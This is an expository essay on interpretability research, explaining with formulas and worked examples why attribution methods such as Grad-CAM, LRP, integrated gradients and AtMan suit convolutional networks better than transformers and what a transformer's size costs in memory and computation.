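# Why transformers are harder to explain than convolutional networks

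## What do explanation methods ask of a network, and how do the two designs differ?

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and others soon applied it to images. Researchers had already developed many of their explanation methods on an older design used for images, the convolutional neural network. An explanation method identifies which inputs, or which internal parts of a network, produced a given output. Many of these methods work less well on transformers or require far more computation.

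Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) give an often-repeated account of the difficulty in *ATMAN*, which proposes an explanation method that uses less memory. They argue that transformers' growing size makes them hard to explain, especially with architecture-agnostic methods, which work on any network without rules written for its particular layers. They also compare attention heads, the parallel units into which a transformer divides its attention, to the convolutions of a convolutional network, in that heads "are believed to relate to specific learned features or tasks". They cite only one study for this, Jo and Myaeng (2020).

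The point about size is about how much work an explanation takes, and it could hold for any large network. The remark about heads is about what the network has learned, and if true, it ought to make transformers easier to explain, since one could label each head with its task. When they introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models more interpretable, and after inspecting some examples they wrote that heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

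### Two tasks, three families of method

"Explaining" a network can mean two different jobs. The first is to score how much each input contributed to a single output, such as which pixels led a classifier to the label "panda" or which earlier words led a language model to its next one. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) calls this feature attribution. The second is to describe what an internal component does, whether it is a neuron, a head or a whole layer. Components can be scored too, which the same paper calls component attribution, but each score applies to only one output. A head may contribute heavily to a prediction while nobody knows what it does in general. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) accordingly treats locating the parts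 responsible for a prediction separately from decoding the information in a network's internal vectors. A method can succeed at either job while failing at the other. The argument about size is mostly about scoring inputs, and the belief about heads is about what components do.

Perturbation methods treat the network as a black box. They change part of the input, run the network again and record how much the output changes. The classic version is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image to find which parts mattered for the classification (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving a grey square across the image in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom, and plotting the changes in activation as a heat map. The square can itself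 introduce a feature that the network detects, and using random pixel values instead of grey reduces that risk. For text, the equivalent is to delete one token (a word or part of a word) and subtract the new probability of the output from the old one.

All this needs only forward passes, the ordinary runs from input to output, but many of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate at least about $d$ runs for $d$ input features. Removing features one at a time also misses interactions. If two words carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, so both look irrelevant. The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging the effect of adding a feature over every possible subset of the others. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so in practice people use approximations such as SHAP. Another well-known method, LIME, switches features on and off in many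 combinations, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses its coefficients as the scores.

Gradient methods get their scores from calculus instead. The derivative of the output with respect to an input feature measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that feature, and one backward pass through the network yields the derivatives for all features together. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature turns a measure of sensitivity into an estimate of contribution. The known weakness is saturation: where the output has levelled off, the derivative is close to zero even for a feature that decided the matter. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, adds up derivatives along a straight path from a neutral baseline input $\tilde{x}$ to the actual input $x$:

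$$(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{x}+\alpha(x-\tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The approximation takes several forward and backward passes, which still take little time. But it needs more memory than a forward pass alone, because the computer must keep the activations (the intermediate values of the forward pass) until the backward pass uses them. According to Deiseroth and colleagues, backpropagation allocates almost twice as much GPU memory as the forward pass.

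Relevance propagation also works backwards, but it passes down shares of the output score where a gradient method passes down derivatives. The main family, layer-wise relevance propagation or LRP, comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The output neuron starts with the prediction itself as its relevance. Each neuron $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

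$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

In this rule, $a_i$ is the activation of input neuron $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$, and the sum runs over all inputs of $k$. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive relevance 6 and 2. The shares must add up to the neuron's relevance. This requirement is called conservation, and in the ideal case it holds exactly from layer to layer down to the pixels. In practice, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes, biases and the small constants that prevent division by zero absorb some of the relevance.

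An explanation can conserve relevance and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues gave a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but assigns every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against it. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could meet, so someone has to choose a sensible rule for each kind of layer. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report in *Always Keep Your Promises* that people have had to write these rules by hand, and that attention and skip connections needed new ones. Their own system has rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers. These rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 varied architectures, though a rule that covers an operation can still divide the relevance badly. The need for hand-written rules may therefore come partly from how people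 have built LRP software.

Papers group explanation methods into families differently. Deiseroth and colleagues recognise only perturbation and gradient methods. They class the method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) as a gradient method, although it combines gradients with relevance propagation. Their complaint about memory therefore applies to more than plain gradients. Perturbation methods depend least on the architecture, since they need no access to the inside of the network. Gradient methods need little more than a differentiable network, while LRP depends on the architecture most.

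### A convolutional classifier

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, often three by three. Each filter slides over the image, and at every position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by the same weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. An activation function called ReLU then replaces each negative value with zero. After that, pooling shrinks the map. For example, max-pooling over two-by-two squares keeps the largest of the four values in each square and discards the rest.

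*Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (2021) works through a small one-dimensional example. The input is a signal of 32 samples, and the layer has four filters of five weights each. Each filter fits at 28 positions, so it produces 28 values. Max-pooling in pairs reduces these to 14 values per filter, or 56 in total.

The network then repeats the filtering, ReLU and pooling steps, each time on the maps from the previous round, so a single value in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. It flattens the final maps into one long list of numbers. A fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each number and class, turns this list into class scores.

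### A transformer

A transformer starts from a sequence of tokens. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an interactive teaching tool, splits the phrase "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens, because the last word becomes "em" and "powers". A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses those as tokens. The embedding layer replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, which for text is a row of a large learned table. Each embedding in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues had 512 numbers. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model also adds a vector that encodes the token's position.

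The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original encoder, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block is where tokens exchange information. It multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of one token, compared with the key of another, determines how much of the other token's value the first will take in:

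$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, so $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. In each row, softmax raises $e$ to the power of every score and divides each result by the row's total, so the resulting attention weights are all positive and sum to 1. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the sum of their values, each multiplied by its weight.

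Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. For vectors of 64 entries, the standard deviation is 8, and softmax on such scores would often put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients would then become too small for training to go well.

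An attention block performs this operation several times in parallel, and each copy is a head, with its own query, key and value matrices. The original base model had eight heads per block, each using vectors of 64 entries, so that together they needed about as much computation as a single full-width head. The block joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. The inventors used several heads because, they argued, a single head averages over all its input, while several can draw on different positions and different aspects of the tokens at once. The formula doesn't assign tasks to heads, so any task a head has comes from training.

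The feed-forward block handles each token position separately. It expands the vector, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer, applies ReLU and compresses it again. Vaswani and colleagues note that this can be described as two convolutions of width one, so part of every transformer layer is already convolutional in form. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that most competitive language models now use SwiGLU, a variant that multiplies two projections of the same vector together.

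A skip connection around each block adds the block's input to its output. Ferrando and colleagues therefore describe a transformer as a running vector at each position, to which every head and feed-forward block adds. To keep these vectors at a similar scale, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The original design normalised after each block, but current models normalise before it, and some, such as Llama 2, don't subtract the mean.

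Models that generate text also need a causal mask, which stops each token from drawing on later ones. The model sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. Deiseroth and colleagues warn that this masking might obscure the results of gradient methods. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. A vision transformer that classifies images doesn't need the mask, and typically reads the class from an extra token added for that purpose.

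### Fixed weights and computed weights

Both designs build a new vector at each position as a weighted sum over other positions. *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) even treats attention as a kind of convolution, a "dynamic lightweight" one. In one dimension, and before any activation function, the two sums are

$$y_i=\sum_j w_{j-i}\,x_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}(X)\,v_j$$

The formula on the left is convolution, where $x_j$ is the input at position $j$ and the weight $w_{j-i}$ depends only on the offset $j-i$. The formula on the right is attention, where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ and the weight $a_{ij}$ is a function of the inputs $X$. *A Close Look at Spatial Modeling* (2022) identifies two differences. First, an attention layer connects all positions at once, while a convolution covers only its filter's width and needs a stack of layers to cover more. Second,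 training fixes the weights of a convolution, whereas attention computes new ones for every input. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) treats this second difference as the fundamental one.

Replacing the first of the three tokens in the example above with one whose score is 0 instead of 2 changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second token's weight more than doubles, even though the token and its value are the same as before. In a convolution, changing the input at one position doesn't affect the weights on the others.

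The derivatives differ in the same way. For the convolution, the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $x_n$ is simply the weight $w_{n-i}$, whatever the image. For attention it has two parts, since a token influences the output through its own value and also through its effect on how the layer weights every token:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_n}=a_{in}\frac{\partial v_n}{\partial x_n}+\sum_j\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial x_n}\,v_j$$

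Classic image classifiers use fixed filters, while attention computes its weights from the input. For a fixed filter, the LRP rule is straightforward to interpret, because the weight is a constant and all the relevance goes to the activations. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. *HiLRP* (2026) therefore treats the two cases as separate operations with separate rules, and its baseline rule for the product gives half of the relevance to each factor. The difference between the designs is still easy to overstate. A convolutional network is not linear as a whole, because the input determines which values ReLU sets to zero and which of four values pooling keeps. Some convolutions also compute their weights from the input. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced convolutions that predict their filters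 from the current position in the text, and these did better than strong attention models on several language tasks.

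## Why did explanation methods suit convolutional networks?

Convolutional classifiers are convenient to explain partly because their feature maps keep the layout of the image. Filtering keeps positions in order and pooling merges only neighbours, so a value in the top left corner of a late map comes from the upper left part of the image.

### From feature map to heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used this property to show which region of an image supports a given class. The method works without changing or retraining the network. An earlier method, CAM, works only on networks that average their last feature maps and compute the class scores directly from those averages. Converting the classifier VGG-16 to that form required retraining and raised its error rate by about three percentage points.

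The method starts with an ordinary forward pass and takes the score $y^c$ of the class in question, before the softmax. A backward pass then gives the derivative of this score with respect to every value in the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Averaging the derivatives over all $Z$ positions of map $A^k$ gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

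Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative results to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one map has high values at pointed ears and a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while another has high values at floppy ears and a weight of −0.25. Where the maps have values of 4 and 2, the heat map's value is $0.5\times4-0.25\times2=1.5$. Where they have values of 0 and 4, the sum is −1, which Grad-CAM changes to 0 because it shows only evidence for a class.

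In VGG-16 the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between cells with weighted averages of the nearest ones, stretches the map to the size of the image. The stretched map makes a usable heat map when laid over the image because the cells are in the same order as the blocks. It is blurry, since each cell depends on a wider area than its own block. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because earlier layers capture less of what distinguishes one class from another and the fully connected layers after it have no positions.

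Such a coarse map can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 on pictures from an image search engine to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Grad-CAM showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90%.

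### Dividing the output of a ReLU network

The simplicity of ReLU helps with scoring individual pixels, which requires more than a preserved layout. For example, a single unit that computes $\max(0,\,3a-b)$ outputs 5 when $a=2$ and $b=1$. The derivatives are 3 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, so multiplying each by its input gives scores of 6 and −1, which add up to the unit's output.

The same holds for an entire network of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers, as long as it has no biases (constants added to the sums). If every input doubles, every sum doubles too. ReLU still sets the same values to zero, and max-pooling still picks the same ones. For any positive factor $t$, then, $f(tx)=t\,f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t=1$ gives

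$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=f(x)$$

so gradient times input divides the output exactly. Scaling also leaves the gradient unchanged, which means that it is the same all the way along the straight line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore give the same scores. As Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Marco Ancona and co-workers had shown that two further methods, a common form of LRP and a version of DeepLIFT, also reduce to gradient times input in such networks.

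Real networks do have biases. If the unit above adds 2 before the ReLU, its output becomes 7 while the scores stay at 6 and −1, so 2 units of output can't be attributed to any input. Batch normalisation, a common layer in convolutional networks, has a similar effect. During training it subtracts a feature's mean over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. After training it uses stored values for both, so it multiplies by one fixed number and adds another, whatever the image. Software can merge this step into the neighbouring convolution by changing that convolution's weights and biases, which adds no new kind of operation to the network. Layer normalisation in a transformer, by contrast, computes a new mean and standard deviation for every token.

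ReLU also allows a convenient LRP rule. Its outputs are never negative, so whether an activation raises or lowers a neuron in the next layer depends only on the sign of the weight between them. The rule, which Chefer and colleagues restate, keeps only the positive weights, written $w^+$:

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_i\,w_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_h a_h\,w_{hk}^{+}}\,R_k$$

For each neuron $k$, the shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance and no score can grow out of proportion. The basic LRP rule doesn't limit scores this way. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9 to a neuron, its output is 0.1, and the basic rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 60 for the first input and by −59 for the second.

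The positive rule is more stable, but it hides which inputs counted against the output. In the unit $\max(0,\,3a-b)$ with $a=2$ and $b=1$, it gives all 5 units of relevance to $a$ and none to $b$, whereas the basic rule gives 6 and −1. The positive rule also depends on activations being non-negative, and Chefer and colleagues point out that GELU, an activation function used in transformers, can produce negative values.

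### Blanking out part of an image

Occlusion also works because an image with a blank patch is still an image of the same size, with every remaining pixel in its place. Because filters have fixed weights and a short reach, the patch at first affects only the feature-map values near it. Text is more awkward to perturb because a word has no obvious halfway state, whereas a pixel can fade gradually to grey. Chefer and colleagues write that it is unclear how to apply perturbation methods correctly to discrete tokens.

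Selvaraju and colleagues judged other methods against occlusion by measuring, on 2,510 images, how closely each method's ranking of the parts of an image matched occlusion's. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. But perfect agreement would be 1, so even Grad-CAM matched occlusion only weakly. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, because its patches can distort the result.

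### Heat maps that survive random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps that look like good explanations, such as one that outlines a bird for the label "bird", depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. At each stage they compared the new heat maps with the originals. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

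Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network lost what it had learned, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. Yet in an earlier experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 43 online workers shown Guided Grad-CAM maps picked the right one of two object categories 61% of the time, compared with 44% for guided backpropagation alone.

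With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so a pixel that had counted for the class might now count against it. The outline came from the image itself. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result, especially if many of its pixels were zero.

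In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing general about digits, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so an analyst who saw only the resulting heatmap could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

Convolution itself may be part of the cause. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that applies one three-by-three filter and a ReLU, then adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. Where the image is uniform, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter therefore produces a map that resembles the output of a classical edge detector, which involves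 no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks. If so, the structure that makes convolutional heat maps easy to read can also make them look right when they are not.

Others have since questioned how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. Its experiments put two objects in each picture and trained one network to recognise the first and another the second. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that mattered to the network, so guided backpropagation depends at least partly on training. When a picture contains only one object, a map of its edges looks right whatever the network has learned. The results also depend on how similarity is measured. On an index of how alike two images look, Grad-CAM's maps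 for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The result for plain gradients has held up better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified reacted to random weights.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. Maps made from plain gradients can still look like scattered dots, because gradients in deep networks are often noisy (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, *T-TAME*, 2024). The unit $\max(0,\,3a-b)$ shows how this can happen. With $a=1$ and $b=2.9$, the output is 0.1 and the derivatives are 3 and −1. If $b$ rises to 3.1, the output falls only to 0, but both derivatives become 0. A deep network contains many such units, and an invisible change to the image can turn some of them on or off. SmoothGrad, a common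 remedy, averages the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies.

Many methods also fail to separate one class from another. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a picture contains both a cat and a dog, and guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for either animal. Chefer and colleagues report that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also give similar maps for different classes in practice. So although convolutional networks were convenient to explain, researchers had not necessarily explained them well.

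### Moving Grad-CAM to a transformer

In a vision transformer, the natural counterpart of the last convolutional layer is the output of the last transformer layer. Grad-CAM cannot work there if the classifier uses only the extra class token. The other tokens' final vectors then do not affect the class score, so their gradients are zero.

Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last attention layer. From each head, they took the class token's row of attention weights, left out the token's weight on itself and arranged the rest in the same grid as the image patches. For a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, this grid is 14 by 14, the same size as the feature maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM then treats each head's grid as a feature map.

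The resulting heat map looks like one from a convolutional network, but it is computed from different information. A convolutional feature map records where a pattern occurs, while an attention grid records how much of each patch's value vector the class token takes in, but not what that vector contains. One can also build the grid from the token vectors themselves. Ntrougkas and colleagues do this for their method, which trains a small additional network to produce heat maps. The model they explain has 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. They drop the class token and rearrange the other 196 into 768 maps of 14 by 14.

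Stretching the grid over the image assumes that each late token still represents the patch where it started. In a convolutional network, the filters' short reach supports the corresponding assumption. Attention connects every patch to every other from the first layer, so a late token may carry information from anywhere in the image. Skip connections pass along some of the patch's own content but don't guarantee that it remains the main part of the token. For text, there is no image to stretch the grid over. *Multi-Head Explainer* (Sun and Liò, 2025) gives each token a score when it applies a related method to the language model BERT. It uses only three layers because on some datasets the activations become too smooth after that.

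How well Grad-CAM works on a vision transformer depends on the test. Chefer and colleagues masked pixels from the most to the least relevant and measured the classifier's accuracy, which should fall quickly if the heat map is good. The area under the accuracy curve was 34.06% for Grad-CAM and 17.03% for their own method, so Grad-CAM did much worse, although it was the only older method whose maps differed between classes. Ntrougkas and colleagues ran a similar test, but they filled in the removed areas so that their outlines were hard to detect, and they took Grad-CAM from a public software library. The classifier's average confidence was almost the same with Grad-CAM (29.29%) as with Chefer and colleagues' method (29.28%).

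## What does a transformer's size cost an explanation method?

Deiseroth and colleagues name size as a main reason why transformers are hard to explain. A model can be large in its number of parameters (learned weights), its number of layers, or the length of its input, and each creates a different burden for an explanation method.

### Parameters, depth and length

The number of parameters determines how much memory and computation a single run needs. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 6 billion parameters takes up 12 GB of memory, and one with 34 billion takes up 68 GB. For each token, a forward pass performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or roughly 12 billion operations in the smaller model. The model needs all of this just to produce an output. An explanation method adds more runs, more memory or both.

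Perturbation methods require extra forward passes. Scoring $n$ tokens one at a time takes about $n$ of them, each over about $n$ tokens, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the computation. Exact Shapley values require far more computation, because they need the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of the tokens. At a tenth of a second per pass, the roughly one million subsets of 20 tokens would take 29 hours. A prompt of 165 tokens, the average length in one of Deiseroth and colleagues' tests, has about $4.7\times10^{49}$ subsets.

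Approximations sample only some of the subsets, but they still take a lot of computation. Deiseroth and colleagues say LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand forward passes on a large language model. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended LRP to transformers and compared it with other methods, but tested KernelSHAP, a common approximation of Shapley values, only on vision transformers because of the computation it requires on larger language models. The number of subsets doesn't depend on the architecture, though, so a convolutional network with its input divided into 165 regions would have just as many.

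Gradient methods need only one backward pass, but they must keep activations from every layer for it, so their memory use grows with depth as well as input length. In a model whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, one set of vectors for 1,024 tokens takes 8.4 MB at 16 bits per entry. Each layer produces several such sets, and a model with 32 layers has to keep 32 times as many as a single layer produces.

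A single backward pass can score a model's internal components as well as its inputs. A perturbation method has to switch off each component in turn, so testing every attention head once in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads takes 1,024 runs.

### The attention matrices

Methods that read attention weights also need memory that grows with the square of the input's length. Each head has one weight for every pair of tokens, so storing the weights of 32 heads as 16-bit numbers takes $32\times n^2\times 2$ bytes per layer for $n$ tokens. That is 67 MB for 1,024 tokens and 1.1 TB for 131,072 tokens. One set of token vectors for the longer input takes about 1.1 GB, a thousandth as much.

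Language models can process such inputs because they don't store these matrices. They use fused attention kernels, which are GPU programs that carry out all the steps of attention together. FlashAttention, the best-known one, works through small blocks of queries and keys called tiles. For each tile, it computes the scores, adds the weighted values to a running output, and updates the total that softmax needs for each row. It then overwrites the tile with the next one. At the end, it divides each row of the output by that row's total. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the input length, but memory use grows only linearly.

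A method that needs complete attention maps has to give up this saving. Achtibat and colleagues turned FlashAttention off when they measured the resources each method used, because the methods they were comparing needed the attention weights. On a machine with four 40 GB GPUs, perturbation could explain a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens of context, while their own LRP method ran out of memory. The model's weights contributed to the shortage along with the attention matrices, since at 16 bits each the weights fill 140 of the 160 GB.

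### AtMan

Deiseroth and colleagues designed their method, AtMan, to avoid the backward pass altogether. It is a perturbation method, but it leaves the input text alone and reduces the attention that a token receives inside the model. Let $H_{ji}$ be the score that compares the query of token $j$ with the key of token $i$, before the softmax. To suppress token $i$, AtMan changes its scores in every layer and every head to

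$$\tilde H_{ji}=(1-f)\,H_{ji}\qquad\text{for all } j$$

with $f=0.9$, so each score shrinks to a tenth. The token's value vector stays as it was. AtMan then runs the model and measures the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the output under study. The token's relevance is the increase in loss:

$$E_i=L(\text{token } i \text{ suppressed})-L(\text{original})$$

In the AtMan paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the output to explain is "fries". The original loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. AtMan suppresses one token at a time, and "burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2. A loss of 14.2 puts the probability of "fries" below one in a million.

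In images, several patches often show the same object, so suppressing one of them may change little. AtMan therefore also suppresses patches whose embeddings are similar to that of the chosen patch, in proportion to their similarity. This improved the results on images, but the method still needs one pass per token. Users can reduce the number of passes by suppressing whole chunks of text. Deiseroth and colleagues split a document of about 500 tokens into roughly 50 chunks and explained answers about it with 50 passes.

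AtMan doesn't have to store the attention matrices either. Each score is a dot product with a token's key, so multiplying the key by 0.1 multiplies all of that token's scores by 0.1. One could scale the key this way and then run a fused kernel as usual.

Deiseroth and colleagues measured the memory and time that explanation methods need on a single 80 GB GPU, for inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens. They compared their own method, AtMan, with that of Chefer and colleagues, which needs a backward pass. AtMan used about as much memory as a plain forward pass. Chefer and colleagues' method used more than twice as much, so it failed on the larger models and longer inputs. Even gradient times input, which computes derivatives only for the input, needed over 50% more memory than a forward pass and failed on the 34-billion-parameter model.

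In exchange, AtMan takes longer to run. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took one to three seconds of computation, about ten times as long as Chefer and colleagues' method. The passes are independent, so spare GPUs can run them in parallel, which gives a result in under a second. But the total computation stays the same, and running several passes on one GPU uses more of its memory.

### How good are AtMan's explanations?

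Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on SQuAD, a set of texts in which people had marked the answers to questions, and on OpenImages, a set of photographs in which people had outlined objects. They measured precision as the share of all relevance that fell inside the marked answer or outlined object. They used GPT-J for text and MAGMA for images, each with about 6 billion parameters.

| Method | SQuAD precision (%) | OpenImages precision (%) |
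|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Gradient times input | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 55.2 |

The image scores are less impressive than they look because the outlined objects cover 56% of the picture on average. A map that gave every patch the same relevance would therefore score about 56%. AtMan scores less than ten points above that, and Grad-CAM scores slightly below it. On SQuAD, the marked answer averages 3.4 tokens in a text of 153, so a uniform map would score only about 2%.

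The image test also offers some evidence on whether explanations get worse as models grow. AtMan's precision was 64.8% on a MAGMA model with 13 billion parameters and 1.2 points lower, at 63.6%, on one with 30 billion.

These averages can hide a weakness in AtMan. It suppresses a token by multiplying its attention scores by a factor that shrinks them towards zero, which raises any score that is negative. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and −2, giving attention weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Suppressing the first token reduces its score to 0.2 and its weight to 0.30, as intended. Suppressing the third changes its score from −2 to −0.2, which raises its weight from 0.01 to 0.07. If the loss then goes up, AtMan counts the third token as relevant, although the original output may hardly have depended on it.

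The result also changes if we add 3 to all three scores, even though this leaves every attention weight unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The third score is then 1, and suppressing it *lowers* its weight to 0.005. Two networks that compute exactly the same outputs could therefore get different explanations from AtMan.

Adding a negative number to the score would avoid both problems. Adding $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, divides the token's share by ten relative to the other tokens, whatever the sign of its score. Deiseroth and colleagues tried this variant because a score of zero still leaves a token with some attention. On images, it did slightly better than multiplication when they suppressed single patches but slightly worse when they suppressed similar patches together, so they kept multiplication. Their tests don't show how often negative scores distort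 an explanation.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AtMan differently, by replacing tokens or pixels with zeros in the order the method ranked them, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A large area means the ranking matches what the model uses. When a vision transformer classified photographs, AtMan scored 0.70, compared with 0.01 for random scores and 6.19 for their own method. On film reviews, AtMan scored −0.20, slightly worse than random. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, it scored 3.31, compared with 10.93 for their method.

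AtMan did much better on questions about a text. The token it ranked highest was in the marked answer 86% of the time for one model and 88% for another, compared with 96% and 94% for Achtibat and colleagues' method. AtMan probably did better here because an answer is usually in one place, while the tone of a review is spread over many words, so suppressing any one of them changes little. Achtibat and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they tuned AtMan's settings on part of the data.

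### Recomputing activations to save memory

Gradient methods can also use less memory, usually through gradient checkpointing, which stores the activations of a few layers and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs them. In a model with 64 layers, the forward pass can save only the input to every eighth layer. The backward pass starts with the last eight layers, runs them forward again from their saved input, computes their gradients and discards their activations, then does the same for the eight layers before them. Memory holds at most eight saved inputs and the activations of eight layers at once, instead of the activations of all 64.

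With $N_L$ layers, the best checkpoint spacing is about $\sqrt{N_L}$, so memory grows with the square root of the depth. Achtibat and colleagues give this figure in a table but write in the text that memory grows with the logarithm of the depth. The table is right for the procedure they describe, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Logarithmic memory is possible with recursive checkpointing, which saves the activations at the middle of the network, treats the second half in the same way, and then returns to the first half. However, many layers then run forward more than twice.

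Checkpointing weakens the case for AtMan because it adds only one forward pass, while AtMan needs 144 passes for an image. The memory saving that Deiseroth and colleagues describe for Chefer and colleagues' method came from computing gradients only for the attention tensors, not from checkpointing. AtMan keeps its advantage when even a checkpointed backward pass doesn't fit in memory, as with the 70-billion-parameter model above.

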